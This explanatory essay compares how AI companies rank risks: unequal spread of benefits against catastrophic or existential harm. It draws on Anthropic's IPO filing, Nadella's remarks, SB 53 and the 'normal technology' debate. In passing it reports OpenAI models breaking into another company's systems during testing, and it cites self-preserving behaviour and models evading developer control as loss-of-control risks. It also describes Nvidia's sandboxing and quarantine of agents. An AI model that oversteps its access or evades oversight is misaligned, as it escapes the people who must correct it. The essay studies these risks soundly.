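# How AI companies rank the risks of AI: unequal benefits and existential catastrophe

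## The two concerns and the companies that voice them

AI companies disagree publicly about what it would mean for the technology to go wrong. Some executives worry mainly that its benefits will spread too slowly or reach too few people, firms and countries. Others worry mainly that AI will cause an enormous number of deaths or that people will permanently lose control of it. How a company ranks these worries affects what it asks of governments, what it builds and who it allows to use its products.

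Two statements from 2026 show how much the concerns differ. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI would avoid being a speculative bubble only if "the benefits of this are much more evenly spread", according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described concerns, some of them inside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It did so in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells stock to the public. Anthropic attached conditions, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces in full: the danger arises if developers neglect safeguards and oversight, and particularly if people misuse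 the systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy.

Neither company denies the other's worry, and they disagree mostly about which to put first. Nadella told a conference in November that "we are in a world of hurt" if alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) does not happen (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*). Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

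### How a framing works

A risk framing is a way of presenting AI's dangers that selects a problem, a cause, a judgement about who deserves blame and a remedy. These four parts come from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who argued in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them stand out in a text, so that the audience leans towards a particular account of all four. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

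What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman points to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the psychologists described one response as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die. Entman also cites survey research in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the interviewer presented the issue as civil liberties, and supported compulsory testing when the interviewer presented it as public health. The AIDS case is closer to the dispute over AI, because both descriptions were reasonable and each left out a consideration that the other emphasized. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it changed anyone's mind.

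Nadella's concern has all four parts. The problem is a world in which a few AI models capture the value while other industries and poorer countries go without. In an essay of 14 June 2026, which the Miami Herald described, he said part of the cause is that firms hand their accumulated knowledge to a model whose maker then sells the same capability to all their competitors. His judgement is that there is "no societal permission" for an AI future that hollows out whole industries. His remedy is broader access, lower costs and AI that complements workers. He has returned to the idea of permission several times. "Social permission" is his term for the public agreement that AI needs to keep using scarce resources such as energy. In a June 2026 interview, which Fox Business covered in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, he said the industry would have to earn it with more than narrative.

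Anthropic frames the risk differently. The problem it describes is death or disempowerment that could extend to everyone. In its prospectus, the company gives two kinds of cause. The first is *misuse*, the deliberate use of AI by people to do serious harm. The second is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Under loss of control, the company lists misalignment, mistakes in specifying a system's objectives, and self-preserving behaviour. The remedy is safeguards, oversight and security, and to some extent Anthropic itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that the company presents its own share sale as a step towards reducing the danger. The moral judgement is the least developed of the four parts. The founders write in their letter to shareholders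 that anything so powerful can serve "for ill as well as good", but they do not say what the people who build it owe to everyone else. In Entman's account, a text can carry a frame without containing all four parts.

A third division, over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, is easy to confuse with this one. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that moral argument about AI centred on this question of pace. Wanting AI to spread is different from wanting it to advance faster. According to Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, Nadella argued in a December 2026 essay that existing models are already capable enough for much everyday office work.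 A person could accept that and push hard for wider use, yet still want the most advanced models to be developed more slowly.

### Belief, priority and emphasis

An executive's statement about AI risk may reflect how likely they think a disaster is, which risk they would address first, or only what they chose to emphasize to that audience. Journalists and critics often confuse these.

Beliefs about probability are the easiest to recognise because they are stated as numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a probability above 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It is unclear from the newspaper's wording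 whether that means all humans or a great many. Both estimates are personal judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

Ranking a risk is different from estimating its probability. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out", but he gave no probability of disaster. A person can rank extinction first while thinking it only 1% likely, because so much would be lost. Someone who thinks it 20% likely can still work on something else because they see no useful way to reduce it.

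The risks a company emphasizes depend on its audience. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and shareholders can sue over an omission, so lawyers have reason to include everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business matters such as staff, regulation and contracts for computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The complaint has some force, because the passage about risks to humanity reports that people have raised concerns but gives no probability, while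 Amodei has given numbers of his own.

Nadella changed his beliefs about alignment, but his emphasis hardly moved. In October 2026 he said he had been wrong to think that alignment would come with scale. In the December essay he called the debate over how to pace AI development "the right debate to have", but, as Constantin reports, he gave most of his attention to how much intelligence a given office task is worth paying for. An outsider cannot tell from the essay whether his priorities had changed.

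### The terms

*Diffusion* is the spread of AI use across people, firms and countries. *Access* is the ability to use AI, whether or not one uses it. *Distribution* is who receives the income, services and other gains that AI produces. A woman with a phone and a free AI account has access, and she adds to diffusion when she uses the account. Her place in the distribution depends on how AI affects her wages, her taxes and the prices she pays, so it can change a great deal even if she never uses AI. *Concentration of power* occurs when control over AI, wealth or decisions passes to so few people or organizations that others cannot check them.

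Nadella's remarks at Davos combine several of these. His mention of benefits concerns distribution. His test for a bubble was whether companies outside the technology sector gain, which concerns distribution among industries but doesn't address how employers and employees divide the gain. He also wanted uptake outside the developed world, which is diffusion. The Irish Times adds that figures from technology companies, including Microsoft, show adoption concentrated in richer countries.

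AI can be widely diffused while its gains are narrowly distributed, and the reverse, as an invented example shows. Two countries each have 1,000 workers and a handful of people who own the AI companies, and in each country AI yields 100 units of gain a year. In Country A, 80% of workers use AI, but the owners keep 90 units, which leaves the workers 0.01 each if they split the rest evenly. In Country B, only 20% of workers use AI, and the owners keep 30 units. All 1,000 workers share the other 70 equally, perhaps through a tax or cheaper medical care, and get 0.07 each. A worker in Country B, who has probably never used AI, gains seven times as much from it as a worker in Country A, even if both have the same access to it.

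Someone who puts diffusion first will fairly object that the example holds the total fixed, when the point of wide use is to make it larger. Country A has four times as many users as Country B. If gains rose in proportion, its total would be 400 units, and its workers, still getting a tenth, would have 40, against 70 in Country B. Country A's total would have to reach 700 for its workers to draw level. Wider use can therefore make up for an unequal division, but only if the extra gain is large enough or the division also changes.

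The usual definition of *existential risk* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes it as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorted the outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. On Ord's account, a regime that used AI to hold power for ever could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

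Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord's use of "humanity" includes new kinds of moral agent that humans might create. A future in which people die out and AI systems flourish would therefore not automatically count as an existential catastrophe under either definition. However, most readers of a company's warning about "risks to humanity" will take it to be about people, and under the definition above, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it.

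*Catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. How large is a matter of choice, and legislators have had to choose. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways:

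- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The smallest death toll that meets the Californian test is 50 people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, some 160 million times as many. A phrase like "catastrophic or existential", which Anthropic's prospectus uses, covers that whole range, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone how alarmed the company is.

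### Two hard cases

Suppose that AI takes over bookkeeping, and that within two years a country's 400,000 bookkeepers have lost their work. This is successful diffusion, since employers adopted the technology quickly and completely. The harm is in distribution, because employers and their customers gain while the bookkeepers lose their wages. It is not existential, nor is it a catastrophe under SB 53, because lost wages are neither injuries nor damage to property and no incident of the listed kinds has taken place. But it is close to what Nadella had in mind when he wrote about hollowed-out industries, so he argues for spreading AI widely and also fears one result of its spreading fast. Amodei raised a larger version of the same worry in 2025, when he warned that AI may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Harm on that scale might well be called catastrophic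 in ordinary speech, though it would still fall outside California's definition.

The other case is a disaster that kills a million people, say through a pathogen that a small group engineered with a model's help. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its most capable models could already meaningfully help people who seek biological weapons. A million deaths would be 20,000 times the SB 53 threshold for deaths. It would also be about one person in 8,000, and humanity has recovered from COVID-19, which killed several million people at the lowest count. So the event is catastrophic but not, by itself, existential. It could contribute to an existential catastrophe if, for instance, it set off a war between nuclear powers or gave a government an excuse for permanent emergency rule, but each of these further steps would need its own argument. Distribution matters here too, because if vaccines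 reached rich countries a year before poor ones, the delay would determine where many of the million died.

### The companies

The table lists seven companies, what they sell and what their leaders usually stress. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI draw mainly on public statements collected by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The institute takes a side in the dispute, and its collection stops in November 2025.

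| Company | What it sells | Usual emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude models, largely to businesses and programmers | Misuse and loss of control; also job losses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, and models for other companies' software | Very large benefits, with potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini models | Divided: leaders of its laboratory, Google DeepMind, discuss extreme risks; Google's own leaders stress opportunity |
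| Microsoft | Office software, cloud computing, Copilot assistants | Diffusion, cost and social permission |
| Meta | Advertising on its social networks; its own AI models | Present-day risks, and strong AI in untrustworthy hands |
| Nvidia | The chips on which most AI runs | Adoption by every industry and country; impatience with "doomer" talk |
| SpaceX/xAI | Rocket launches, satellite internet, the Grok models | Little from the company on extreme risk; frequent warnings from its chief executive, Elon Musk |

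Describing companies by their usual emphasis leaves out a good deal of disagreement inside them. Pichai, who made the remark about missing out, heads the company that owns Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Of the seven companies, Meta has most consistently dismissed talk of extinction. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called such fears "complete B.S.", and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a moral panic. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that it makes sense to worry about bioweapons.

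The companies had been closer to agreement earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by the day of publication, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. The Future of Life Institute lists the signatories from the companies. Dario Amodei and three colleagues from Anthropic's leadership signed, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one of its other founders and a member of its board. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, signed from Google DeepMind. Two co-founders of xAI and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also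 signed. The institute lists no one from Meta.

In Entman's terms, the sentence contains a problem and a judgement but no cause or remedy. It ranks the risk of extinction without giving a probability. These omissions are probably why rivals could sign it together, since a person who wanted government licences for AI and a person who wanted none could both agree to "a global priority". For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what any signatory would later support. Three and a half years on, it mainly shows that leading people at five of the seven companies in the table were willing in 2023 to sign a statement that mentioned extinction.

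### Why "near-term" and "long-run" mislead

People often call the worry about unequal benefits near-term and the worry about catastrophe long-term. Zuckerberg made this distinction in 2024, when he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see.

Catastrophe is no longer only a long-term concern, if it ever was. In September 2026, as Ortutay reports, Amodei warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. A system with that capability might never use it, but the warning is still about the near future. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, which concerns the distribution of benefits, covers five, so by the estimates of Anthropic's own staff, the two kinds of harm would arrive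 over much the same period.

Spreading the benefits of AI may take longer. Anthis and colleagues note that computers arrived in the 1970s and 1980s, long before the large productivity gains people expected from them, and that AI may be repeating the pattern. The benefits of electricity took even longer to spread. Factories needed decades to reorganise around it, and roughly 700 million people live without it more than 140 years after the first public power stations opened.

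## The argument for putting the spread of benefits first

Executives who put the spread of benefits first rarely defend the ranking itself. They give speeches about adoption and, on other occasions, dismiss talk of extinction. Their remarks, together with the academic work that supports them, amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A general-purpose technology (one that is useful in almost every industry, like electricity) makes a society richer through wide use, not through its invention.
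2. The use of AI is uneven.
3. Uneven use forfeits large gains, or costs AI the public consent it needs.
4. Catastrophe is remote, or ordinary means can handle it.

The first three premises show only that the spread of benefits matters. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster could accept all three and still put disaster first, so the ranking depends mostly on the fourth premise.

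### Wide use and wealth

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the fullest defence of the first premise in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that countries rise by spreading new technology through their economies, rather than by dominating the newest industry and taking the profits before rivals catch up, as an older theory holds. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the leading science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American firms, which spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and later cars, and to American colleges, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the methods. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread through more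 of the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

Ding's other historical case is Britain's industrial revolution. Three cases are a small sample, and the countries differed in many ways besides their engineers. Ding also aims to explain why one country gets ahead of another, which doesn't settle whether most people in the leading country live better.

Economists have measured how long technologies take to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies arriving faster. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and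 Martí Mestieri separated the date a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. They found that over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Their finding is more useful for AI, since a chatbot can reach Lagos on the day it reaches London. If the pattern holds, the more important gap will be in how much people use it.

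Part of the delay comes from reorganising work. The economic historian Paul David describes this for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

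Nadella made a similar point at Davos in January 2026, in conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he recalled that the insurer Generali had dealt with its field agents by fax and office memo until spreadsheets and email changed the whole process. He expected AI to require a similar change, and said firms that had seen no quick rise in productivity still had "to do the hard work".

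So the first premise is well supported for national income, but it needs qualifying when applied to people. The best counterexample is the first industrial revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages between 1780 and 1840. Output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by 12%. Machines were spreading through British industry for much of that time, and for two generations most of the gain went to the people who owned them.

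Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the gains from AI to reach people without special arrangements. When asked about proposals for the American government to own shares in AI companies, he said that the companies' success already lifts the stock market, generates taxes and creates jobs (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). These benefits reach some Americans much more than others, because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. They do little for a worker in Nigeria, whose government collects no income tax from Nvidia's staff.

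### How uneven the use is

Two companies that sell AI publish regular measurements of its use by country. One of them, Microsoft, estimates through its AI Economy Institute the share of people who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. Worldwide, the share rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second half. In the second half, it was 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "global North" and 14.1% in the global South, and the gap had grown from 9.8 percentage points to 10.6. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64%. The United States, where developers train most of the leading models, ranked 24th with 28.3%, which is consistent with Ding's view that inventing a technology and spreading it are separate achievements.

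Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. The adjustments matter most in countries where people go online mainly by phone, which are often the poor countries whose position is in question. The measure also counts anyone who used AI at all, so a student who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

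Anthropic's Economic Index has a different starting point, which is a sample of conversations with Claude. For each country the company divides the share of Claude use by the share of working-age population:

usage index = (country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of working-age people)

A score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Countries with 1% higher income per head had scores about 0.7% higher on average. The January 2026 edition found that use was evening out between American states, but found no sign of poorer countries catching up.

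The index covers one company's product, only where the company offers it, so China is missing. Programmers are heavy users of Claude, so some of Singapore's lead over Nigeria may only reflect where software firms are. The index also measures the volume of use, so a few thousand professionals who use the product heavily can raise a small country's score even if most of its people never use it.

The divide looks much wider in Anthropic's data, where Singapore's score is 23 times Nigeria's, than in Microsoft's, where the global North's rate of use is less than twice the South's. The contrast is exaggerated because the first figure compares two countries and the second compares two halves of the world. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if AI resembled the technologies Comin and Mestieri studied, which arrive almost everywhere but are used heavily in only some places.

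One objection is that AI is spreading very fast without anyone putting its spread first. Microsoft counted 1.2 billion users by November 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, which was faster growth than any earlier technology in its comparison. Demand alone may be enough to achieve most of the spread. If so, a government or company has more to gain from working on problems that customers will not pay to solve.

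Nadella would reply that a count of users is the wrong measure. He agreed at Davos that companies can deliver AI's output "pretty evenly around the world", and said software developers in Jakarta, Istanbul and Mexico City were not very different from those in Seattle. He was more worried about what people would do with it. When he was growing up, he said, learning Excel or Word helped a person in the global South get a job. Smartphones spread further than PCs, but people used them largely for consumption, and phone skills didn't lead to jobs in the same way. He wants AI to restore that route into work, and said the breadth of people's skills was the factor most strongly tied to diffusion. He said diffusion also requires capital and a modern electricity grid, and that governments would have to supply most of the grid.

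Many companies also use AI without gaining much from it. *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% said their companies had got nothing out of AI. Only 10% to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs. The survey came out in January 2026, before that year's more capable models, and executives may be poor judges of small savings spread over many staff. But if more than half of companies get nothing from AI, adding users will not by itself produce the gains claimed in the first premise.

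### Missing out as a "risk"

The best-known form of the third premise is Sundar Pichai's remark that the biggest risk could be missing out. People usually call something a risk if it could leave them worse off than they are now, but a country that misses out on AI is only poorer than it might have been. Pichai compares outcomes with that richer future instead of the present, so he counts the possibility of missing a gain as a risk of loss. The disease experiment that Entman cites depends on the same change of starting point.

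Huang went further at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Boss Presses G20 Ministers to Build AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as saying that being left behind "is the single worst outcome". Unlike Pichai's "could be", this wording rules out anything worse. As a general ranking, it is false unless catastrophe is excluded, because a catastrophe that killed a country's people would also leave that country behind.

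Forgoing a benefit can be a harm, though critics sometimes say it isn't. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI drivers would prevent most of those deaths. If they would prevent half, each year of delay means about 20,000 more deaths, and calling those deaths a forgone benefit does not comfort the families. The same applies to a medicine that AI might have found sooner.

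Missing a benefit still differs from suffering a harm in two ways. First, a delayed benefit can usually still come later, so the loss is limited to the years of delay, although anyone who dies waiting loses the benefit entirely. Second, people judge causing a death more severely than failing to prevent one, and a company that sells a dangerous product owes its victims something that a company slow to sell a useful product doesn't owe the people who went without it. Missing out still matters, but two losses of the same measured size can deserve different treatment, and using the word "risk" for both obscures this.

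### Bubbles and public consent

In Nadella's version of the third premise, AI itself loses public support if the benefits stay narrow. He told Fink that AI will keep its social permission to use energy only if the resulting *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models process and produce, improve health, education, public services and business in every sector. "Diffusion is everything", he said. He gave the modest examples of a doctor who spends more time with a patient because AI writes up the notes, and a farmer in rural India who asks a chatbot in a local language about a subsidy and has it fill in the form.

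His bubble test is a separate argument, about whether customers outside the technology sector are gaining enough to keep paying. He added that about half of Microsoft's capital spending is outside the United States and depends on demand there, which will exist only if local economies gain. Narrow benefits would therefore be bad for Microsoft's investors. But it is harder to rank a burst bubble alongside existential catastrophe. When the dot-com boom collapsed in 2000, shareholders lost fortunes, but the cables remained and the internet kept spreading.

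Social permission is the better argument, because a public that withdrew it could stop the gains as well as the investment. There is some evidence that this permission is at risk. Boak found Americans objecting to new data centres and fearing lay-offs and higher electricity bills, and Asharq Al-Awsat describes a growing backlash ahead of the November 2026 elections. But uneven use may not have caused the backlash, which grew in a country where, on Microsoft's figures, people were nearly twice as likely to use AI as the world average. Using ChatGPT for a year may not make a household resent its electricity bill any less.

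Faster adoption could weaken the public permission for AI that Nadella wants to protect. Fink raised this at Davos when he asked whether Nadella's "surplus" meant fewer workers. He then asked about diffusion, and Nadella answered that question instead. If a company introduces AI and cuts a third of its staff, its use of AI rises, but its former employees have a new reason to oppose the technology.

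Huang answers that AI will automate tasks while the purpose of each job remains, and he told the G20 ministers that the idea of all jobs disappearing was "just nonsense". Few serious critics predict the end of all jobs, and Huang doesn't address the harder case, in which a substantial minority of people lose theirs. The journalist Derek Thompson gives Huang some support. He argued in May 2026 that American unemployment was still below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. His observation is more credible because he is not optimistic about AI's other dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). But changes of this kind are slow to show up in national averages, and we can learn little from those averages about young people whom firms never hired.

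### How much rests on premise 4

A rough calculation shows how much the ranking depends on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a country's income is 100 units a year, AI would raise it to 110, and extra precautions would delay the rise by five years. The delay would lose the country 50 units. The country would earn 11,000 units over a century with AI, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy all of that income. The precautions are therefore worth the delay if they lower the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.45 percentage points (50 divided by 11,000). If AI would double income instead, the delay would lose 500 units out of 20,000, and the threshold would rise to 2.5 points. The calculation includes only income, and putting any value on lives would lower both thresholds.

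A reduction of that size is well below Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, but it would be impossible if the risk were zero. The precautions must also work to justify the delay. Someone could therefore defend premise 4 by arguing either about how likely catastrophe is or about whether special measures would help.

### Huang's case

Huang relies mainly on the first. He told CBS in September 2026, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He was talking about 2030, so the figure covers less than four years. In July he had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", without giving a date, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Yet TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan* reports that he told Rogan, some months before the CBS interview, that such an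 outcome was "extremely unlikely".

"Extremely unlikely" and "0%" lead to different conclusions. One chance in 10,000 of killing 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on American roads in twenty years. A government that spends heavily on road safety could reasonably spend something on reducing that risk. The expected deaths are zero only if the probability is zero, and Huang has given no argument that it is. He says the warnings have no basis in science, and has questioned the motives of the people who give them. The first complaint has some merit, because nobody can derive a figure like Amodei's from data, but it applies equally to an estimate of zero.

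His positive argument compares AI to cars. At the G20 meeting, he said that AI could become safer as it advances, as cars did, according to a paraphrase by Hong (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. In June he emphasized people's behaviour instead. He told Boak that critics once portrayed cars as killers of children, and that society responded with sidewalks and crosswalks and stopped children from playing in the street.

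The record partly supports him. American road deaths fell from about 24 for every 100 million miles driven in 1921 to a little over 1 today. But the critics he mentions were right that cars killed children, and engineers did not achieve the fall alone. Congress authorised national safety standards for new cars in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Conner adds an awkward comparison with commercial aviation, where passenger deaths are close to zero in most years, and attributes the difference to what political leaders accept as "safe enough". Americans drive far more than they fly, but flying is also much safer per mile. Regulators require manufacturers to show that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers. Anyone who wants AI to follow the history of transport still has to choose between the example of cars and that of airliners.

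The comparison with car safety fails for extinction. Cars became safer because each crash killed a few people and taught the survivors something. Huang has urged governments to "regulate actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm, which is sensible advice for any danger that leaves a society able to regulate afterwards. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* notes that new requirements could cut into the industry's profits.

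Huang also wants AI companies to put engineers to work on safety and verification. He told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". In late September 2026 Nvidia released a platform for controlling *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. As Hong describes it, one part confines an agent to an isolated environment, with limited access to files, networks and passwords. Another runs on separate hardware and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. Huang said when announcing the platform that AI would fulfil its potential only "if we solve AI safety".

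That sentence is hard to reconcile with a zero chance of disaster, because if safety remains to be solved, the chance depends on whether engineers solve it in time. The more coherent reading of Huang is that he expects them to succeed and would stop if they failed. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes him as saying that if laboratories insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". On this reading, he agrees with the people he criticises that uncontrollable AI would justify a shutdown, but disagrees with them about whether anyone is close to building it.

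### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case, which does not depend on the risk of catastrophe being zero. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can use to transform their societies and still control. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species. A technology that is "normal" in their sense could still have enormous effects.

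The central claim of *AI as Normal Technology* is that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effect on society. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank illustrate the stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals make simple apps with it, and eventually whole institutions adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and improving the model removes few of them. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better systems exist and the drawbacks of keeping the old one are plain.

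The same chain is meant to limit catastrophe. The essay argues that people will want to see an AI system work reliably on minor tasks before they give it power. If it misreads instructions badly enough to cause a disaster, the problem would probably show up while the stakes were low. People can also restrict what a system is able to do, regardless of its inclinations. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that a model that improved its own design would still face external limits.

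Rapid progress in AI therefore does not refute them. They predicted slow effects even if abilities kept advancing, and said in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's mind. This means that news about AI does not undermine the thesis, but it also makes the thesis difficult to test. They call it "almost tautological" for people who share their view of how technology affects society. They do make two predictions that could fail, which are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

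Critics have mostly disputed the inference that AI's dangers will be manageable because its effects will be gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that the labour market of 2035 will probably still be recognisable, but argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for machines that replace people in most work within a few decades.

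Another difficulty is that harm can begin before deployment. According to the guide, both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing before deployment. The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, but it happened at the stage the theory treats as relatively safe.

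### Resilience as the ordinary means

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan responded in 2026 to Thompson, who had accepted their account of jobs but rejected their account of danger. They said the two accounts rest on different arguments, and conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can download a model and start using it that evening. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to prepare.

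They recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by months at most, so restricting access would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only that long. To delay it further, governments would have to license models, suppress open ones, and extend their powers again with each advance.

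Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, anyone could download tools that automatically search programs for flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of knowing their own systems, and software became safer. The transition was still painful. Early in the internet's history, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. For biological weapons, they would put controls on the steps that come after getting the information, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

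This is the strongest support for the fourth premise because it defends both halves: the special measures would achieve little, and cheaper ones would help whether or not the threat came from AI. But it addresses misuse better than loss of control. Bug bounties and DNA screening stop some attacks from any source. To answer the risk of a system evading human control on a large scale, the argument needs the separate claim that control is not very hard. The case from cybersecurity also depends on having time to repair the damage, and there might not be enough time after the release of a sufficiently lethal pathogen.

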